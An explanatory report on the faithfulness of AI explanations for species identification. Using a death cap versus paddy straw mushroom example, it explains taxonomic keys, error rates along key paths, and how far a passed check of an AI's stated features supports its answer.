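# Feature-based justification as a check on the faithfulness of AI explanations

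## When is an AI's explanation of an identification faithful?

Identification means assigning a specimen, image or case to an existing named category, such as a species or a disease. AI systems often identify things from photographs, and many also give reasons. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what actually determined the system's output. Reasons can be accurate and persuasive but unfaithful, and a person who sees only the answer usually cannot tell whether they are faithful.

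Suppose a forager in a park photographs a mushroom from above, showing a brownish cap in grass, and asks an AI assistant what it is. The assistant names the paddy straw mushroom, *Volvariella volvacea*, which people grow and eat across much of Asia, and gives its reasons: a grey-brown cap, pink gills, no ring on the stem, and a sac around the base. The mushroom could also be a death cap, *Amanita phalloides*. One cap contains enough poison to kill a healthy adult, according to the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Deathcap Mushroom*, and people have picked death caps thinking they were straw mushrooms.

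Biologists call an observable feature, such as spore colour, a character, and its possible values, such as white and pink, character states. The two mushrooms share some states that look distinctive, including the sac at the base and gills that stop short of the stem. But the death cap usually has a ring, a skirt of white membrane around the upper stem, and its gills are white. A *Volvariella* has no ring, and its gills turn pinkish as it matures. The Beaty Biodiversity Museum's *Amanita phalloides* adds that the death cap's spores are white, while those of *Volvariella* are salmon-pink. These are diagnostic characters, meaning that they separate the proposed name from the names it could be confused with. Cap colour is a poor one here, since straw mushrooms have grey or brown caps and old death caps are often brownish too. The better ones are under the cap, which the forager did not photograph.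 Even there, a missing ring doesn't rule out a death cap, because rough handling can rub the ring off.

### How the models arrive at a name

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled photographs rather than writing rules about features such as gills or rings. The classifier is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the right labels get high scores. The early layers come to respond to edges and basic shapes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and deeper layers combine those into more complex patterns. The training procedure does not require these patterns to match the features listed in a field guide.

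iNaturalist is a website where people post photographs of wild organisms. Its help page *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* explains that the site's classifier has learned to recognise typical iNaturalist photos of a species, not the species itself. The classifier will probably fail to identify pinned insects, because most of its training photos show insects in the wild. The suggestions on the screen also depend on information outside the photograph. According to iNaturalist's description of the system, the site combines the classifier's ranked list with records of what people have observed within 100 kilometres.

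This kind of classifier outputs no reasons. Anyone who wants them has to add a second process, such as a method that marks the pixels that most influenced the score or a program that writes a sentence about the picture.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns each possible next token a probability given the tokens so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives in its standard form:

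p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model generates the name of a mushroom and the reasons for it by the same process, repeatedly adding to the text so far. If the name comes first, the model continues a text that already contains the words "paddy straw mushroom", and a likely continuation is a general description of paddy straw mushrooms. The model could produce that description no matter what led it to the name.

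Many current systems reverse the order and write intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before the answer. The name then formally depends on the written reasons, since they are among the tokens that precede it, but this doesn't show how much it depends on them. Language models can also carry out several steps of inference in their hidden activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, without writing them down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this process and lists as an open question whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

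A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A visual encoder typically cuts the photograph into small patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these through a connecting component to the language model, so that the probability of the next word depends on both the picture and the text. The forager's assistant is such a model. Its picture contains no information about gills, but the phrase "pink gills" can still be probable because it so often accompanies the name in writing. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) call this language dominance in *Journey Before Destination* and regard it as the most common cause of statements that do not fit the image. They also point out that the answer can come directly from the hidden features, while the chain of thought only justifies it.

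A post-hoc explanation is produced after a decision, by a different process from the one that made it. The coloured pixels and the added sentence are clear examples. So are reasons that a language model writes after the name, because the computation that produces them comes after the one that fixed the name. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but the way they are produced doesn't guarantee it. A chain of thought appears before the answer, but it may offer no more assurance if the answer was already fixed when the writing began.

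### Three questions about the reasons

A feature-based justification is a set of stated features together with a rule that leads from them to a name. The justification on the forager's screen is grounded if the stated features are present in the specimen or image and the system read them from there. It is valid if the step from features to name follows a rule that competent people accept, such as one from a taxonomic key, which is a published set of questions about characters. It is faithful if these features determined the system's output. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

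Suppose that, given the original photograph, the assistant wrote its reasons first, and the words "pink gills" and "no ring" determined the name it gave. If it had written "white gills" and "a ring" instead, it would have answered "death cap". Its reasons are then faithful, and the rule is a sound way to choose between these two species. But the photograph was taken from above and doesn't show the gills, so the assistant's statement about them would be a guess even if the forager turned the mushroom over and found that they were pink.

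The explanation is not valid if the assistant gives the brownish cap as its only reason. The cap is brownish, but even if its colour did drive the output, the name does not follow from it. Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria's *Death Cap* lists pale brown among the death cap's colours, along with white, yellow and green. An answer that sounds more learned can have the same defect. Given a side view, the assistant might cite the sac at the base and the gills that stop short of the stem. Both statements would be true, but they fit either mushroom.

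An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer has no visible fault. The forager digs up the whole mushroom, photographs it from the side and from below, and writes, "I think this is a straw mushroom." The new pictures show pink gills, a bare stem and a sac. The assistant cites all of these and gives the right name. But it took the name from the message alone, and would have given the same name for a mushroom with white gills and a ring. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, treats faithfulness as accuracy about the causal factors behind an output, and a user's stated belief can shift an answer without appearing in the reasons. Records of nearby sightings could do the same if the assistant suggested a species because of location but explained the choice by its gills.

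This last failure matters less when the forager can check the explanation. Someone who has the whole mushroom and knows how to examine it can verify the features and the rule, which then support the name for that specimen regardless of what happened inside the network. Faithfulness becomes important when nobody can check the features independently, or when people use the explanation of one identification to predict how the system will identify the next mushroom.

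The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish groundedness from validity much as this report does, but they find that "faithfulness" has two meanings. Most often it means that a text is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which combines grounding and validity. It can also mean that a text accurately describes the model's internal process, which is how this report uses the word. The "visual faithfulness" that Uppaal and colleagues measure is what this report calls grounding.

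A faithful explanation of a model can still mislead about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that both track a phenomenon perfectly, one through an internal structure that matches the phenomenon's and the other through a structure of its own. A faithful explanation of the second model describes the model's structure, and a scientist who takes it for the structure of the phenomenon believes something false. Similarly, a forager who correctly learned that a classifier separates the two mushrooms by the kind of lawn behind them would understand the classifier better without learning anything about the mushrooms.

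### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is the property people most often mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its training rewards explanations that resemble what a person would say, whether or not they reflect how the other model reached its decision.

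*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language systems, uses two extreme cases to separate an explanation's faithfulness from how convincing it is. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could understand it. If users were asked which features they would rely on and then given their own answer as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model. The assistant's reply is close to the second case if its reasons merely repeat what is in field guides about straw mushrooms.

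An odd explanation can therefore still be faithful. If the stated reason for identifying a mushroom as a "straw mushroom" is the texture of the lawn, either the explanation is wrong about the model, or the model really does rely on the lawn and the explanation has exposed it. Readers who prefer explanations that sound like an expert's would discard this one even in the second case, where it is more valuable.

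For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from any evaluation of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Correct answers are no guide to faithfulness either, because a wrong name also has causes, and the forager needs a faithful account of them. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights never showed what the model had used.

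### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

An explanation short enough to read only approximates a very large computation, so for some inputs the two will differ. If faithfulness were a yes-or-no property, one such input would be enough to reject any method. Jacovi and Goldberg think research made up of such refutations is unproductive, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They ask instead how far an explanation can be relied on, for which models and tasks, and for which inputs. For example, an account of how a system identifies mature mushrooms photographed from the side might be reliable for those pictures but not for pictures of unopened buttons.

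The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers cannot read the cause of an output directly from the network. They can inspect every weight, but the weights are not labelled with characters such as the ring or cap. Lyu and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model uses all the information it encodes. For example, a researcher might be able to recover the presence of a ring from the network's hidden activations even though the name depended on the cap alone.

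Researchers infer faithfulness from tests, except where an experimenter has planted the cause of the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) works from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar inputs. If "pink gills" was a faithful reason, an observer who has read it should be better at predicting what the assistant will call a similar mushroom with white gills. Many tests check only conditions that a faithful explanation must meet, so failing one counts against the explanation, while passing raises confidence but doesn't prove the explanation faithful.

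Whether an explanation counts as faithful also depends on the measure used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that the cap's colour and its shape are each enough to produce the name. The model then gives the same name when only the colour is kept, which suggests that colour was the reason, and when only the colour is removed, which suggests that it was not. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. An evaluator still has to decide how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. For the forager, the comparisons that matter are with the death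 cap: the same brownish cap over white gills, the same stem with a ring, and the same photograph sent without the hopeful message.

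## How does a taxonomic key justify a name, and how often is it right?

A taxonomic key turns comparisons of this sort into a procedure that someone else can repeat. Its author decides in advance which characters separate the species in a group and arranges them as a series of couplets. Each couplet has two contrasting statements about the specimen, called leads, and the user follows the one that fits. A lead ends either in a name or in the number of another couplet. Choosing one lead rules out all the names under the other. Computer scientists call this structure a decision tree (Hagedorn, Rambold and Martellos, 2010, *Types of identification keys*).

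The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck published the first modern keys of this kind in 1778, according to the textbook chapter *Plant Identification*. A. P. de Candolle kept the method in the third edition of Lamarck's flora, but warned that a student who had found a name should "take care not to think he knows the thing". In the 1930s botanists began recording characters on punched cards, and by about 1970 computer programs could write keys and guide a user through an identification.

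### A key to the death cap and the paddy straw mushroom

The key below has four couplets and leads to four names. Two are the forager's candidates. The other two are *Amanita ocreata*, a pale and equally deadly relative of the death cap from the Pacific coast of North America, and *Pluteus*, a genus of pink-spored mushrooms that usually grow on wood. The key is only an illustration and can't show what is safe to eat, because it leaves out most gilled mushrooms.

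| Lead | The specimen | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Spore print white | Go to 2 |
| 1b | Spore print pink | Go to 4 |
| 2a | Sac around the base of the stem, usually with a ring higher up | Go to 3 |
| 2b | No sac | A white-spored mushroom outside this key |
| 3a | Cap greenish, yellowish or brownish | Death cap, *Amanita phalloides* |
| 3b | Cap white, turning buff with age | *Amanita ocreata* |
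| 4a | Sac around the base of the stem, no ring | Paddy straw mushroom, *Volvariella volvacea* |
| 4b | No sac | *Pluteus* |

Published keys rely on the same characters. MykoWeb's *Agarics (Gilled Mushrooms)* divides the group by spore colour first, with *Amanita* among the white-spored genera and *Volvariella* and *Pluteus* among the pink-spored ones. Couplet 4 follows *Volvariaceae*, from Fungi of Saskatchewan, in which a sac leads to *Volvariella* and no sac leads to *Pluteus*. Both of the forager's candidates have a sac, but its colour may help to separate them. Jackson's *Paddy straw mushroom* describes the straw mushroom's sac as dark brown, and the Beaty Biodiversity Museum describes the death cap's as white.

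To take a spore print, the user lays the cap gills down on paper, waits some hours and looks at the colour of the powder that falls. Gill colour is quicker to check but less reliable, because a young straw mushroom still has white gills, which would lead the user to the wrong branch at couplet 1.

A photograph taken from above lets the forager answer only couplet 3, on cap colour, but the forager must answer couplets 1 and 2 first. A side view would also show the ring, but perhaps not the sac, because the base of a death cap often sits deep in the ground. Duffy warns in *Toxic Fungi of Western North America* that pulling the mushroom up instead of digging it out may leave the sac in the soil. No ordinary photograph of a growing mushroom shows a spore print.

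Some specimens can't be identified with a key even when the user has them in hand. Jackson states that nobody can tell death caps from straw mushrooms in the button stage, before the outer skin breaks, which is when people most like to eat straw mushrooms. The Beaty Biodiversity Museum reports that in 2008 a woman in British Columbia ate death caps she had identified as straw mushrooms, and recovered after a long hospital stay. The museum adds that a mushroom in her region that looks like a straw mushroom is probably a death cap, because straw mushrooms are rare or absent there. A key based only on a specimen's features doesn't take into account how common each species is.

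### What the path to a name establishes

A path through the key is a conjunction of observed states:

white spore print AND sac AND greenish, yellowish or brownish cap → death cap

pink spore print AND sac AND no ring → paddy straw mushroom

The argument works by elimination. The author supplies a closed list of candidates, the user's observations rule out all but one, and the specimen gets that candidate's name. This can fail if the user misreads a character, the author recorded a species incorrectly, or the specimen's taxon isn't on the list. If a key has no exit such as lead 2b, a user who keeps choosing leads will reach a name for any specimen.

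The key is published, so anyone can check whether the step from features to name is valid. Grounding depends on how carefully the user observed the specimen. If the user follows the key honestly, the justification is also faithful, because the user reaches a name only by answering the questions, and a different answer would have led to a different result. For example, a user who has found a sac, a bare stem and a brownish cap will reach "death cap" if the spore print is white and "paddy straw mushroom" if it is pink. Faithfulness is no longer guaranteed when the user already has a name in mind and interprets the couplets to reach it.

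A key with two leads per couplet can separate at most 2ⁿ species in n steps, so the longest path in a key to N species must have at least log₂ N steps. A key to 200 species needs a path of at least eight steps, because seven can separate only 128.

Badly arranged keys take far longer to use than well-arranged ones. *Principles of interactive keys* (Dallwitz, Paine and Zurcher, 2000) gives the two extremes for 64 species. Each identification takes six steps if every couplet halves the remaining species, but an average of 32.5 if every couplet separates a single species from the rest.

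### How authors choose the characters

An author who wants a key with short paths should begin with the character that divides the species most evenly. *A comparison of different criteria for selecting binary tests in diagnostic keys* (Gower and Payne, 1975) compares five formulas for choosing among characters with two states. The key's author draws up a table of species and characters, in which each entry is yes, no, variable or unknown. For each character, p is the proportion of species marked yes, q the proportion marked no, and r the proportion marked variable or unknown. Species in the r group must be placed on both branches, because a specimen might give either answer.

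The ideal character has p = q = ½ and r = 0. One of the five formulas measures how far a character falls short of that ideal:

C = ½[(p − q)² + 3r²]

The author uses the character with the lowest score, then repeats the calculation within each branch. For the four names in the mushroom key, three of the characters score as follows.

| Character | Death cap | *A. ocreata* | Straw mushroom | *Pluteus* | p | q | r | C |
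|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White spore print | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sac at the base | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Ring on the stem | varies | varies | no | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Spore colour ranks highest, as it does in the published keys. The ring ranks lowest because, according to Duffy, it can disappear with age in both *Amanita* species. Couplet 2 therefore uses the ring only as a supporting character, qualified by "usually".

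Gower and Payne concluded that their own new formula was best for two-state characters and that C was satisfactory. They also pointed out that choosing the best character at each step, without looking ahead, can produce a longer key than necessary. But searching through all possible keys was impractical for most real data, which might cover several hundred groups. Most people who had written programs that build keys this way found the results at least as good as keys made by intuition.

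A character that splits the taxa evenly is of little use if users misread it. Pankhurst (1971), in *Botanical Keys Generated by Computer*, defines a good character as one that is easy or cheap to determine and likely to be read correctly, and he would put the most reliable characters at the start. An unreliable character causes the most errors there, because every specimen passes through couplet 1 but only a few reach any given couplet near the end. His program also let the key's author give common species more weight, which shortened the paths to them.

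### Keys that let the user choose

In a multi-access key, the user decides which characters to enter and in what order. *The Dual Polyclave* (Payne, Lamacraft and White, 1981) describes how this worked with punched cards. In one version, each character state had its own card, and each species had the same position on every card. A hole there meant that the species could show that state. The user stacked the cards for the observed states and held them up to the light, which shone through only at the positions of species that fitted every observation.

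Computer versions do the same with a table. The user enters a state, the program removes the species that don't match, and these steps repeat until one species is left. A user whose specimen has lost its ring can leave the ring out. A user who can't decide between two states can enter both, which still removes the species that show neither.

Beginners who choose characters freely may spend time on ones that all the remaining species share. Payne and colleagues proposed a second set of cards to show which characters could still separate the remaining species. Dallwitz and colleagues' program Intkey ranks the characters again after each answer. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, experts gain the most from free choice because they can start with a character state they know to be rare and eliminate most of the list at once.

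Multi-access keys can also tolerate mistakes. In an ordinary key, a single wrong choice leads to a wrong name unless the author foresaw it. Intkey has a tolerance setting. When the tolerance is zero, the program removes any species that differs from the specimen in even one character. When it is one, the program removes only species that differ in two or more, so a single mistake by the user or the author of the table no longer eliminates the right species.

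This works only if the species differ in enough characters. If two species differ in just two of the characters entered, one mistake can leave the specimen equally far from both. The right name is guaranteed despite one mistake only if every other species differs from the right one in at least three of those characters. The death cap and the straw mushroom would meet that condition with spore colour, the ring and the colour of the sac, provided the death cap still had its ring. Dallwitz and colleagues therefore want tables with far more information than a single path requires. A table copied from an ordinary key lacks the extra information, so its users end up needing the same characters as they did with the key.

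They also object to the way some programs hide or grey out states that none of the remaining species shows. If the user has already made a mistake, the hidden state may be the true one, and the display then encourages answers that agree with the mistake. In Intkey the user can still select such a state, which empties the list and brings up the message "No matching taxa remain", a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

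### How often users reach the right name

Morse, Tardivel and Spicer (1996), in *A Comparison of the Effectiveness of a Dichotomous Key*, tested woodlouse keys on 72 second-year zoology students at the University of Sheffield, only one of whom had identified woodlice before. The researchers randomly assigned each student a printed key, the same key with clickable links, or a multi-access key built from the same information. Each student practised on one species and then tried to identify a live woodlouse of another species.

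The students named 53 of the 72 woodlice correctly, or 74%. (One sentence of the report gives 66%, but its tables all show 53.) Of 24 students, 20 correctly named *Philoscia muscorum*, which takes 6 couplets to reach in the printed and clickable keys. For *Armadillidium vulgare*, which takes 7 couplets, 19 of 24 were correct, but for *Porcellio scaber*, which takes 11, only 14 of 24 were. Morse and colleagues note that the longer path may not be the only reason, since *P. scaber* is also less distinctive than the other two.

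The type of key made little difference. The multi-access key gave 19 right answers out of 24, the printed key 18 and the clickable one 16. However, the test didn't show multi-access keys at their best. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers filled in the multi-access key's table only from the printed key and left many entries unknown, so it lacked the surplus information that such keys depend on.

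The students had some sense of when they were wrong. Of the 21 who called their answer "definitely correct", 18 were right, as were 33 of the 41 who chose "probably correct" and 2 of the 9 who chose "don't know". But nobody rated an answer as probably or definitely incorrect. Of the 18 students who gave a wrong name and rated their confidence, 11 thought they were probably or definitely right, so following a key evidently gave some of them unwarranted confidence.

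Wäldchen, Wittich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards more effective identification keys*, examined the individual steps of a key. In an online survey, they asked 484 people 25 questions each about plant characters such as leaf shape or flower type. Each question came with six photographs of the plant, and the possible answers were shown as small drawings with a brief explanation. The survey covered 43 characters, each with two to nine states, and yielded 12,077 usable answers.

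People chose the right state 79% of the time. Experience helped only slightly, with novices scoring 78% and the most experienced group 82%. Accuracy varied much more by character. Participants were right 98% of the time about whether a flower was nodding or upright, but only 58% of the time about the structure of the petal edge. They did better on flowers than on leaves, and worse when there were more states to choose from. Wäldchen and colleagues advise designers of keys to expect about 20% wrong answers even from experts.

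### How errors add up along a path

A user who follows an ordinary key to the right name must normally get every couplet right. If the chance of a correct answer at step i is aᵢ, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of reaching the right name is the product

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

or aⁿ when all the steps are equally reliable. Pankhurst gave the example of a key to 50 species, which needs about six steps. If users answer each step correctly nine times in ten, they get the right name with probability 0.9⁶, or about one half. He thought this was one reason why keys to more than a few hundred species were rare.

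| Accuracy per step | 7 steps | 8 steps | 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 19% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 43% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 66% | 57% |
| 0.97 | 81% | 78% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 92% | 90% |

We can use the same formula to estimate the accuracy per couplet from the woodlouse results. It is (19/24)^(1/7), or about 0.97, for *A. vulgare* and (14/24)^(1/11), or about 0.95, for *P. scaber*. These figures are rough because each is based on 24 students, a third of whom used the multi-access key, which has no couplets.

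The calculation suggests that the number of steps explains much of the difference between the species. If students had answered the couplets for *P. scaber* as reliably as those for *A. vulgare*, about 17 of 24 would have reached the right name after 11 steps. The actual number was 14, and chance could easily account for a gap of three students. Harder couplets may have contributed, but the experiment can't show that they did.

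By the same formula, the plant survey's accuracy of 0.79 per step would lead to the right name only 19% of the time over seven steps, while 79% of the students succeeded with the woodlouse that took seven couplets. Several differences between the studies help to explain why accuracy per step was 0.79 in one and 0.97 in the other.

The students could turn over a live animal, while the survey participants had photographs, in which some characters are harder to judge, although the researchers had checked that each one was visible. The students also chose between two leads at a time, in a key from a series that aims at simple, well-written guides with diagrams and colour plates. Many of the survey questions had more than two answers, and there was no glossary. Some of the errors were disagreements about words. For example, identification books describe the white water lily's leaves as round,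 but no participant chose that answer, and almost all chose kidney-shaped. An author who knew about such disagreements could allow for them when writing a key.

More importantly, the woodlouse figure reflects how well students caught their mistakes as well as how well they read characters. A student who chose the wrong lead might reach a couplet where neither lead fitted, or see that the picture of the supposed species looked nothing like the animal, and go back. Mistakes corrected in this way don't appear in the results. The survey, by contrast, counted every first reading and gave participants no later step at which they might notice a mistake.

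The timings in both studies fit this account. In the survey, slow answers were more often wrong, presumably because people hesitated over the hard questions. Students who reached the right name took longer on average than those who did not (18 minutes 46 seconds against 14 minutes 22 seconds). Morse and colleagues suggest that the successful students may have worked more carefully, or spent the extra time checking descriptions and photographs, but they did not watch the students closely enough to know.

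The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because mistakes in the survey clustered on particular plants. Of the 665 combinations of a character state and a species tested, most participants gave the wrong answer for 81, but they had almost no trouble with others. When mistakes cluster, users get more whole identifications right than the average accuracy per step would suggest. If half the species in a key were so easy that users got every step right, and users got each step right only 58% of the time for the other half, the average per step would still be 0.79. Over seven steps, however, users would name about 51% of specimens correctly instead of 19%, and nearly all of the correctly named specimens would belong to the easy species.

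Wäldchen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their survey about how well people name species. It is better evidence about which questions a key should avoid. Small error rates still compound over any long chain of observations, including one made by a vision-language model. With eight steps, the minimum for 200 species, 95% overall accuracy would require about 99.4% accuracy at every step, unless the procedure includes a way to catch mistakes.

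### Specimens that do not fit the key

Even a careful observer may get the wrong name if the right species is missing from the key. The online key *Volvariella & Volvopluteus* explains that taxonomists recently moved some relatives of the straw mushroom, with large spores and caps that are sticky when fresh, into their own genus. These relatives also have pink spores, a sac and no ring, so someone following couplet 4 would misidentify them as paddy straw mushrooms. The key's author could add a couplet that separates sticky caps from dry ones. But Naturalis' *Volvariella volvacea* describes the straw mushroom's own cap as somewhat sticky when young, so someone using the new couplet would misidentify some real straw mushrooms.

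Pankhurst recommends including as many details of each species as possible, so that a specimen whose species is not in the key has more chances to mismatch the description. Finding the specimen in an unlikely habitat or region for the proposed species is another warning. Both checks depend on the user noticing the conflict and taking it seriously, even though the key has just produced an answer.

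Variable species cause a different problem. Duffy describes a form of the death cap that is completely white from the start and looks like *Amanita ocreata*, so it would get the wrong name at couplet 3. The usual solution is to let a species appear in more than one place in the key. Here, lead 3b could go to another couplet that tests the flesh with a drop of potassium hydroxide, which turns *A. ocreata* bright yellow and leaves the death cap unchanged. Two different conjunctions would then lead to "death cap", one through the colour of the cap and one through the chemical test. De Candolle already used this method. Dallwitz and colleagues point out that authors can't use it freely, because every repeated name lengthens the key and increases the number of characters a typical identification requires.

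Sometimes the user can't answer a couplet because the plant isn't in flower or part of the specimen is missing. If the user guesses, the final name doesn't show that evidence was missing. *Plant Identification* recommends trying both branches and seeing which description fits better. The number of branches grows with each unanswerable couplet, but even an inconclusive result is informative. If the forager follows both branches wherever the photograph from above gives no answer, the brownish cap excludes *A. ocreata* and leaves the death cap, the straw mushroom, *Pluteus* and many white-spored mushrooms outside the key. The forager then knows that the photograph doesn't support a name and that the next step is to take a spore print.

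Putting several characters in each lead can reduce both misreadings and dead ends. If a couplet uses three characters, and users read each one correctly 90% of the time, make independent mistakes and follow the majority, they take the right branch about 97% of the time. The success rate of Pankhurst's six-step key then rises from 53% to 84%. The gain is smaller in practice. Pankhurst observes that several characters that divide a large group in the same way are hard to find, especially near the top of a key, and that users often check only one to save effort.

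Any of these failures can leave the user with a wrong name that looks like a valid result. Dallwitz and colleagues therefore treat every identification as a hypothesis and tell the user to compare the specimen with a full description, illustrations, or specimens that experts have named. Many keys list further characters beside each name to help with this check.

Characters the user has not yet examined are the most valuable in this comparison, because checking the same ring or leaf edge again may only repeat the first mistake. Intkey can produce a short description that separates one species from all the others by characters not used in the identification. For a supposed straw mushroom that came out at lead 4a, the colour of the sac would be such a character, and a white sac would be a reason to stop and take the spore print again.

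## What can a check of the stated features prove?

When an AI assistant names a mushroom and gives reasons, a person who has the mushroom can check those reasons in two steps. The first is to compare each stated feature with the specimen. The second is to see whether the stated features lead to the name in a published key. An explanation that cites pink gills fails the first step if the gills are white, and one that cites only a brownish cap fails the second.

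Neither step involves examining the assistant. Suppose two assistants receive the same photographs and the forager's message, "I think this is a straw mushroom." One identifies the mushroom from its gills and stem, and the other takes the name from the message. Both answer "paddy straw mushroom" and give the same true reasons. The person checking them has the same specimen, key and text in both cases, so both explanations must get the same result, although only one is faithful. Examining the mushroom more carefully wouldn't help, because the assistants differ only in how they reached the answer.

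Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created this situation deliberately. In one task, a language model had to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with either Tonga or France. One version of the model kept the real capitals. Another had a false capital for one of the two countries, so it could use only the weaker relation between a city and its country. Both versions should choose France. The explanation that Paris is the capital of France, as Athens is of Greece, supports that answer and would pass a check against an atlas, but it is unfaithful to the second version.

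### Justifying a name and explaining how it arose

Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrives at an idea and what supports it. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, named these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He pointed out that a mathematician finds a theorem one way and presents it another. Actual thinking is vague and skips steps, so a theory of knowledge replaces it with a "rational reconstruction", a series of steps that would justify the result. Reichenbach did not consider it an objection to such a reconstruction that nobody had actually thought that way.

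Many later philosophers took this to mean that they should study only justification. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that Reichenbach himself also gave philosophy the task of describing knowledge as it really is. He required a reconstruction to correspond in some way to actual thinking, so he was not defending arbitrary reasons invented afterwards.

An experienced mycologist may recognise a death cap at a glance and only then write down its white spores, ring and sac. If those observations are correct, they justify the name even if something else about the mushroom prompted it. An assistant's reasons can justify a name in the same way. If the assistant cites pink gills, finding that the gills are pink supports the name, but it isn't evidence that the assistant chose the name because of them. That is a claim about the assistant and needs separate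 evidence.

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Many participants did not notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. If someone praised the smile in the photograph, the smile may well have been there, so a check against the photograph would have succeeded. The researchers could tell that the reasons did not explain the choice because they had a separate record of which face each participant chose.

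### Answers that come with a proof

Computer science has a precise form of justification that works regardless of how a program found its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm certifying if it returns each answer with a witness, an easily checked proof that this particular answer is correct. A separate program, the checker, receives the input x, the answer y and the witness w, and accepts them only if w proves that y is correct for x.

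Their first example uses a network of points joined by lines. The program must determine whether someone could colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. When a certifying program answers yes, it also returns a suitable colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colours. When the program answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours have to alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The checker only has to confirm that the loop closes, that its length is odd and that all its lines exist in the network.

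Users don't need to know how the program found the loop or why every network that can't be coloured contains one. A valid witness proves the answer even if the program's code is secret or someone has tampered with it. However, McConnell and colleagues stress that the proof covers only this input, so the program may still fail on others. A rejection doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the fault may be in the witness alone.

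A feature-based justification resembles a witness, with the specimen as the input and the name as the answer. Checking either one requires the original input. Someone checking a program that sorts a list has to compare the output with the original list as well as confirm that it is in order, because the program may have lost or replaced some entries. Similarly, someone checking an assistant's list of features has to compare it with the mushroom as well as run it through an identification key.

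Writing a checker also requires defining the problem completely. While designing checkers for the software library LEDA, Mehlhorn and Näher discovered that one of its programs assumed a network without isolated points, although this was not in its specification. A key relies on a similar hidden assumption if it works only for specimens of the species it includes.

The two cases differ in the strength of the proof. An odd loop makes the colouring impossible, but pink spores, a sac and a bare stem only make "paddy straw mushroom" more probable, since some of its relatives share them. How much more probable depends on the kind of check.

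### How much a passed check is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a model names 1,000 mushrooms and gets 900 right, and that an independent observer checks the stated features of each one. When the name is right, the features pass in 95% of cases. The rest fail because, for example, the model described a feature wrongly but still gave the right name. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a name is right once its features have passed:

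P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

The result depends mainly on how often the features pass when the name is wrong. If the model cites characters that look-alikes share, such as a sac at the base and gills that stop short of the stem, they might pass in 40% of wrong cases. A pass then raises confidence from 90% to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.040), or about 95.5%. If it cites diagnostic characters such as spore colour, they might pass in only 5% of wrong cases, and a pass raises confidence to about 99.4%. If the model checks its own features and always passes them, confidence stays at 90%.

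| Kind of check | Right names that pass | Wrong names that pass | Chance that a passed name is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, shared characters | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 95.5% |
| Independent, diagnostic characters | 855 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 99.4% |
| Model vouches for itself | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% |

Making the features more accurate for correctly named mushrooms would help little. Even if all 900 right names in the first row passed, confidence would rise only from 95.5% to 95.7%. Choosing features that would expose a wrong name is much more useful.

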